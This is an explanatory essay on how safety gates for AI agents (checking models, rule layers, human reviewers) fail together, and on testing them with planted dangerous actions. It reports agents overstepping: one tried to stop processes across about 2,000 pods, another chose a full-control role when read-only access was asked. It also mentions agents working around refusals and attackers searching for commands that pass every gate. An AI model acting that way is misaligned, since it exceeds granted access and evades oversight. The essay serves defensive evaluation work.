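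Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed fewer than 1% of the tests.

If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This actually happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

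Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misstated what they had done.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models in five harnesses to write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs took the same shortcut of drawing a circle through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

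Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the 387 came from one poor program, which failed 10,469 times and which two better programs can outvote. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models were more varied than programs from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

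Gates usually differ from a vote because any one of them can block an action. This catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Two gates that each block 1% of harmless actions will together block up to 2%.

### A rule layer and four checking models

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on gates. It used 1,119 actions, each labeled by whether a gate should allow it, warn about it or block it, and 560 were labeled "block". Four checking models and a rule layer with 174 text patterns judged every action. Three of the models were Claude models, and the fourth was recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

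| Gates | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint rate | Observed joint rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule layer and a checking model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two checking models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

When one of these two checking models missed an action, the other missed it 49% of the time. In beta factor terms, they behaved as if about 46% of their misses had a shared cause. The rule layer missed only 12% of the actions that the model paired with it had missed, which is close to its usual miss rate.

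The difference between the pairs is too large to be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the rule layer and the model together probably miss 0.5% to 2.6% of such actions, and the two models together probably miss 3.5% to about 7%.

But Yang did not prove that the rule layer and the checking models are independent. For the pair in the table, the odds that the rule layer misses an action could be anywhere from 63% lower to 79% higher when the model has missed it. The rule layer also had an advantage because it comes from Yang's own software, whose developers had tuned it on 300 of the actions and added rules after finding gaps with another 630. On the remaining 189 actions, which it was not designed for, it missed 46 of the 87 that it should have blocked.

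The result was weaker on another team's collection of risky commands. The rule layer's overlap with each model was about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though still less than the models' overlap with each other.

The gates also received only the proposed action, not the user's request, so the study can't show whether two checking models would both mistake the same vague request for consent. That mistake was a common reason for misses in Anthropic's tests.

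### Counting equivalent layers

Yang proposes a single number for how much a set of gates is worth. Let P_joint be the share of harmful actions that pass every gate, and let g be the geometric mean of the k gates' miss rates. Then

g = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ)^(1/k)

n_mult = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

n_mult is the number of independent gates, each with miss rate g, that would let through the same share of harmful actions as the actual gates do together. For the two checking models, g is 10.5% and P_joint is 5.2%, so n_mult is 1.32, compared with 2 if they were independent.

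One might expect two gates that miss exactly the same actions to score 1, and they do if their miss rates are equal. If the rates differ, the lowest possible score is higher. A set of gates never misses more than its best gate does, so

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

The next table also gives the floor for each combination. Unlike the previous table, it counts a verdict of "send this to a person" as a miss.

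| Gates | If independent | n_mult | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two checking models | 2 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude models | 3 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Four checking models | 4 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one checking model | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rule layer and four checking models | 5 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

All four models together were worth less than the rule layer combined with any one of them. The last row rests on only two joint misses, so it is very uncertain. Adding another company's model made little difference. When Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, its pairs with the other models scored 1.26 to 1.34.

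How a study counts actions flagged for human review can change its conclusions. The OpenAI model flagged 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses, and five of Yang's conclusions depended on this choice. Counting them as misses is the safer assumption because people catch so few dangerous commands.

### What a new gate adds

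A gate can do well when tested alone and still add no protection when combined with others. If it reliably detects commands that delete whole databases, but every other gate detects them too, removing it will not let any more of those commands through.

To see what different gates add, Yang took three of the four checking models and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added gate caught. There are four ways to leave out one model, so each row below has four results. In the third row, the added gate is the model that was left out.

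| Added gate | Miss rate alone | Further dangerous actions caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17, 19, 22, 28 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 17, 19, 22, 28 |
| Fourth checking model | 13.3% on average | 0, 3, 6, 13 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 2, 3, 2, 2 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the three models had missed. The crude list of 50 patterns missed most dangerous actions, but it always caught at least two that the other safeguards had missed, and in one case adding it caught more than adding a fourth model did.

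Accuracy still matters. The full rule layer added far more than the crude list, and a gate that misses half of all dangerous actions will let through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are independent. The extra cloud rules might also be useful if the checking models were unavailable. But when a supplier reports that a gate catches 95% of attacks, the customer still doesn't know how many of those attacks its existing gates would have missed.

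### Hard cases and shared weaknesses

Two checking models might fail together because they interpret actions in the same way, or because some actions are hard for any gate to judge. Difficulty alone can make joint failures much more common. Suppose 90% of dangerous actions are easy to judge, and each of two gates misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each gate misses 60% of those. Within each group, the gates fail independently.

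each gate's miss rate = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

joint miss rate = 0.9 × (5%)² + 0.1 × (60%)² ≈ 3.8%

The multiplication rule predicts 1.1%, but more than three times as many actions get past both gates, even though the gates have no weakness in common. A somewhat wider gap between easy and hard actions would produce the full 5.2% that Yang observed.

Real systems concentrate their errors on particular cases. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of decisions in agent tasks in which 14 competent systems made errors in the same 141 situations.

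Yang tried to separate the two explanations by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many of the other gates missed it. When only the two remaining models were counted, difficulty accounted for 54% or 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how the study counted requests for review. When the rule layer was counted too, the figures fell to 32% and 48%. No way of scoring difficulty is clearly right. An action that all the other models miss may be hard for every kind of gate or only for language models, while the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for models.

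The choice of the next gate depends on why the current gates miss the same actions. If the models share a weakness, a different kind of gate should help. If the actions are hard for any gate to judge, the developer may need to give the gates more information or prevent the actions altogether. The developer can find out which explanation applies by testing a proposed gate on the actions that the current gates miss.

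Yang's study did not test the gates against anyone trying to defeat them. Yang acknowledges that even a rule layer and a model that score 2 on ordinary mistakes may offer little protection against an attacker who searches for a command that passes both.

### People and the checking model in the tester study

Anthropic's study of approval fatigue provides the same kind of count for people and a checking model. Each of the 1,053 testers judged one dangerous command, which the model also judged. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

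| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the checker both missed the same 110 of 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. If their misses were independent, we would expect them to share about 100 (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053). The two figures are close, so the testers and the checker may look almost independent.

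The second column shows that testers caught only six of the 116 commands the checker missed, or 5.2%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since six out of 116 is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, still below 13.6%. The testers were therefore less effective where the checker needed help, perhaps because those commands looked less dangerous to both.

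n_mult gives a misleading impression here unless the floor appears beside it:

g = √(0.864 × 0.110) ≈ 0.309

n_mult = ln(0.1045) / ln(0.309) ≈ 1.92

floor = ln(0.110) / ln(0.309) ≈ 1.88

The score of 1.92 is only about a third of the way from the floor, 1.88, to 2, the score if the two safeguards were independent. The floor is what the score would have been if the testers had caught nothing that the checker missed. It is close to 2 because the testers missed so much that g is high, and the checker alone is worth almost two gates with that miss rate.

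The number of extra catches is easier to use when deciding whether to keep the human reviewer. Adding a tester to the checker would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110, or one extra catch for every 175 dangerous commands reviewed. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person would have to review about 175,000 commands for each extra catch, which would take nearly 800 hours at 16 seconds per command.

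This is an argument against having people review every command after a checker, but not against asking users for facts that only they know. The testers also worked without the checker, and they might have paid even less attention if they had known one was in place.

### Testing all the gates with planted actions

Ordinary logs can't provide such a table. Planting dangerous actions, which a company can do to test its reviewers, also works for a whole set of gates:

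1. Collect dangerous actions of each kind, including wrong targets and wrong parameters as well as obviously destructive commands. Add harmless actions to measure false alarms.
2. Replace the real tools with dummies, or change only the text that a reviewer sees, so that an approved action has no effect.
3. Decide in advance which verdicts count as stopping an action, and what happens to a request for human review.
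4. Have every gate judge every action, including those that an earlier gate has already blocked.
5. Record each verdict separately, with the version of the model that gave it.
6. Count the actions that all the gates missed, and the number that each gate caught alone.
7. Report the rates with their uncertainty, and separately for each kind of action.

Step 4 differs from normal operation, where a later gate never receives the actions an earlier one has blocked. Without this step, the developer can't tell whether a gate catches actions that the others also catch. Planted actions for human reviewers should also be rare and spread over normal working days, so that the reviewers don't come to expect them.

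The source of the planted actions also matters, because a checking model similar to the agent's model may approve the same bad actions that the agent chose. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses flaws produced by its partner model with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. A higher miss rate for the partner's flaws is a sign that the two fail together. Developers should therefore test with mistakes from their own agent's past runs as well as commands invented by testers.

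Recording the model version is necessary because a provider may change the model during a test. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 in 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of them, and in 36 of those, only the version field in the log revealed the switch. Versions can differ greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on four of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. (The conditions of the two tests also differed somewhat.)

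#### When nothing gets through

A test in which every planted action is stopped does not show that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 50 planted actions produces no joint misses, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as about 6%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs to test about 3,000 planted actions without a joint miss.

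This method becomes impractical for very low rates. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million actions. Showing that each of two gates misses fewer than one in 1,000 and multiplying the two rates would give the same bound only if the gates fail independently, which is in doubt. Butler and Finelli raise this objection for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

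### Signals to watch in use

A test measures how well the gates work on the day it is run. Afterward, users write new permission rules, the agent receives new tools, and reviewers get used to the prompts. Four kinds of events can show that the gates are getting worse.

| Signal | What to count | A harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled and repeated actions | Actions that the user or agent reverses and soon repeats with a different target or input | The user changed their mind |
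| Overrides | Dismissed warnings, granted exceptions and new "always allow" rules | The gate had been blocking useful work |
| Workarounds | New routes to the same result after a refusal, and outside actions with no matching approval | The agent found a safer method, as instructed |
| Near misses | Harmful actions that a gate stopped before they ran | The agent did more work that week |

The company should divide each count by the number of tool calls, or a month with heavy use will look more dangerous than it was. Changes in these rates are more informative than the rates themselves. A sudden rise in cancelled actions after a model update deserves attention even if nobody knows what the normal rate should be.

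Permission rules are an example of gradual change. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A company that tested its approval prompts in January might have found by summer that many commands no longer triggered them.

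Near misses are the most useful of the four signals because each one shows how an accident could have happened. Anthropic describes two that the checking model stopped. In one, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training work running on hundreds of graphics processors. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

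After such a case, the company can run the blocked action through its other gates in a test environment. If they all allow it, the company had only one effective safeguard against that action. Anthropic's method for grading sessions could also help decide which cases to investigate first. It uses one scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and another for how explicitly the user asked for the action.

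The number of blocked actions, like a user's rejection rate, doesn't measure how reliably a safeguard catches the actions it should block. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a denial. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the checker was useful, but someone would have to examine a sample of the denials to confirm it.

#### Estimating what nobody caught

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times. A company might try the same with two gates. If gate A alone catches a harmful actions, gate B alone catches b, and both catch c, the estimated number that both missed is

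a × b / c

In the tester study, this gives 6 × 800 ÷ 137, or 35, but the true number was 110. The method assumes that the two gates are independent, and even the modest overlap in this study made the estimate far too low. The estimate can serve as a rough minimum when gates tend to miss the same actions, but it can't replace planted actions.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A company has little evidence about a new agent's error rate, so it can begin with strict review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is using this approach for AI that prescribes drugs.

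On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The last column below gives the 3 / n limit for the first two stages.

| Patients | Physician review | Possible error rate if reviewers have found no errors |
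| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Before each prescription | Up to about 3% |
| Up to the 500th | After the decision | Up to about 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Even a perfect record at the end of the first stage would be compatible with a rate of three wrong prescriptions per 100 patients. That rate may be acceptable for a short list of skin treatments, especially since a physician keeps reviewing every decision for the next 400 patients, but it would not be for heparin. At an error rate of 0.6%, an AI system would make about 60 errors in treating 10,000 patients.

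These limits also hold only if the physicians recognize every error. If they notice only half, the true error rate could be as high as about 6% even when they find no errors in 100 patients. The state could measure the share they notice by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the physicians' queue and removing them before they reach a pharmacy.

A small group of patients may also include no unusual cases. If one patient in 200 has an allergy that the system handles badly, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does.

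Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions, counts cases separately for each class of drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class, and about 10% are sampled at random after that. Separate counts are sensible, because 250 correct renewals of one kind of drug are little evidence about another. If reviewers find no errors in the first 250, the upper limit on the error rate for that class is about 1.2%.

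The size of the later sample determines how soon anyone notices a change. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 2%. Each week's sample then has a 33% chance of containing an error, so the first one will appear after about three weeks on average. If the system treats 500 patients a week, about 30 will have received a wrong prescription by then.

#### Applying the stages to agents

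A company could use the same approach to introduce an agent that pays invoices. At first, a person approves each payment. Later, the agent pays immediately and a person reviews every payment the same day, while the bank can still recall it. Finally, the person reviews a random sample and all unusually large payments.

The middle stage works only for actions that the company can undo or that do little harm before the review. An agent that sends confidential documents to outsiders should go straight from full approval to a narrow list of permitted recipients.

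The company should set the number of cases from the error rate it can accept. If it can tolerate one wrong payment in 200, it needs about 600 correct payments before relaxing the review, or about 950 if one error occurs. It should count refunds, payments and changes to bank details separately. It should return to an earlier stage after a serious error, a new tool or a change of model. The 600 correct payments are evidence about the old model, and Yang's results for the two Sonnet versions show how differently a new one could behave.

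No practical number of approvals can show that an agent will almost never make a ruinous payment. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 payments without a ruinous one. The bank's cap on each payment should therefore stay in place at every stage.
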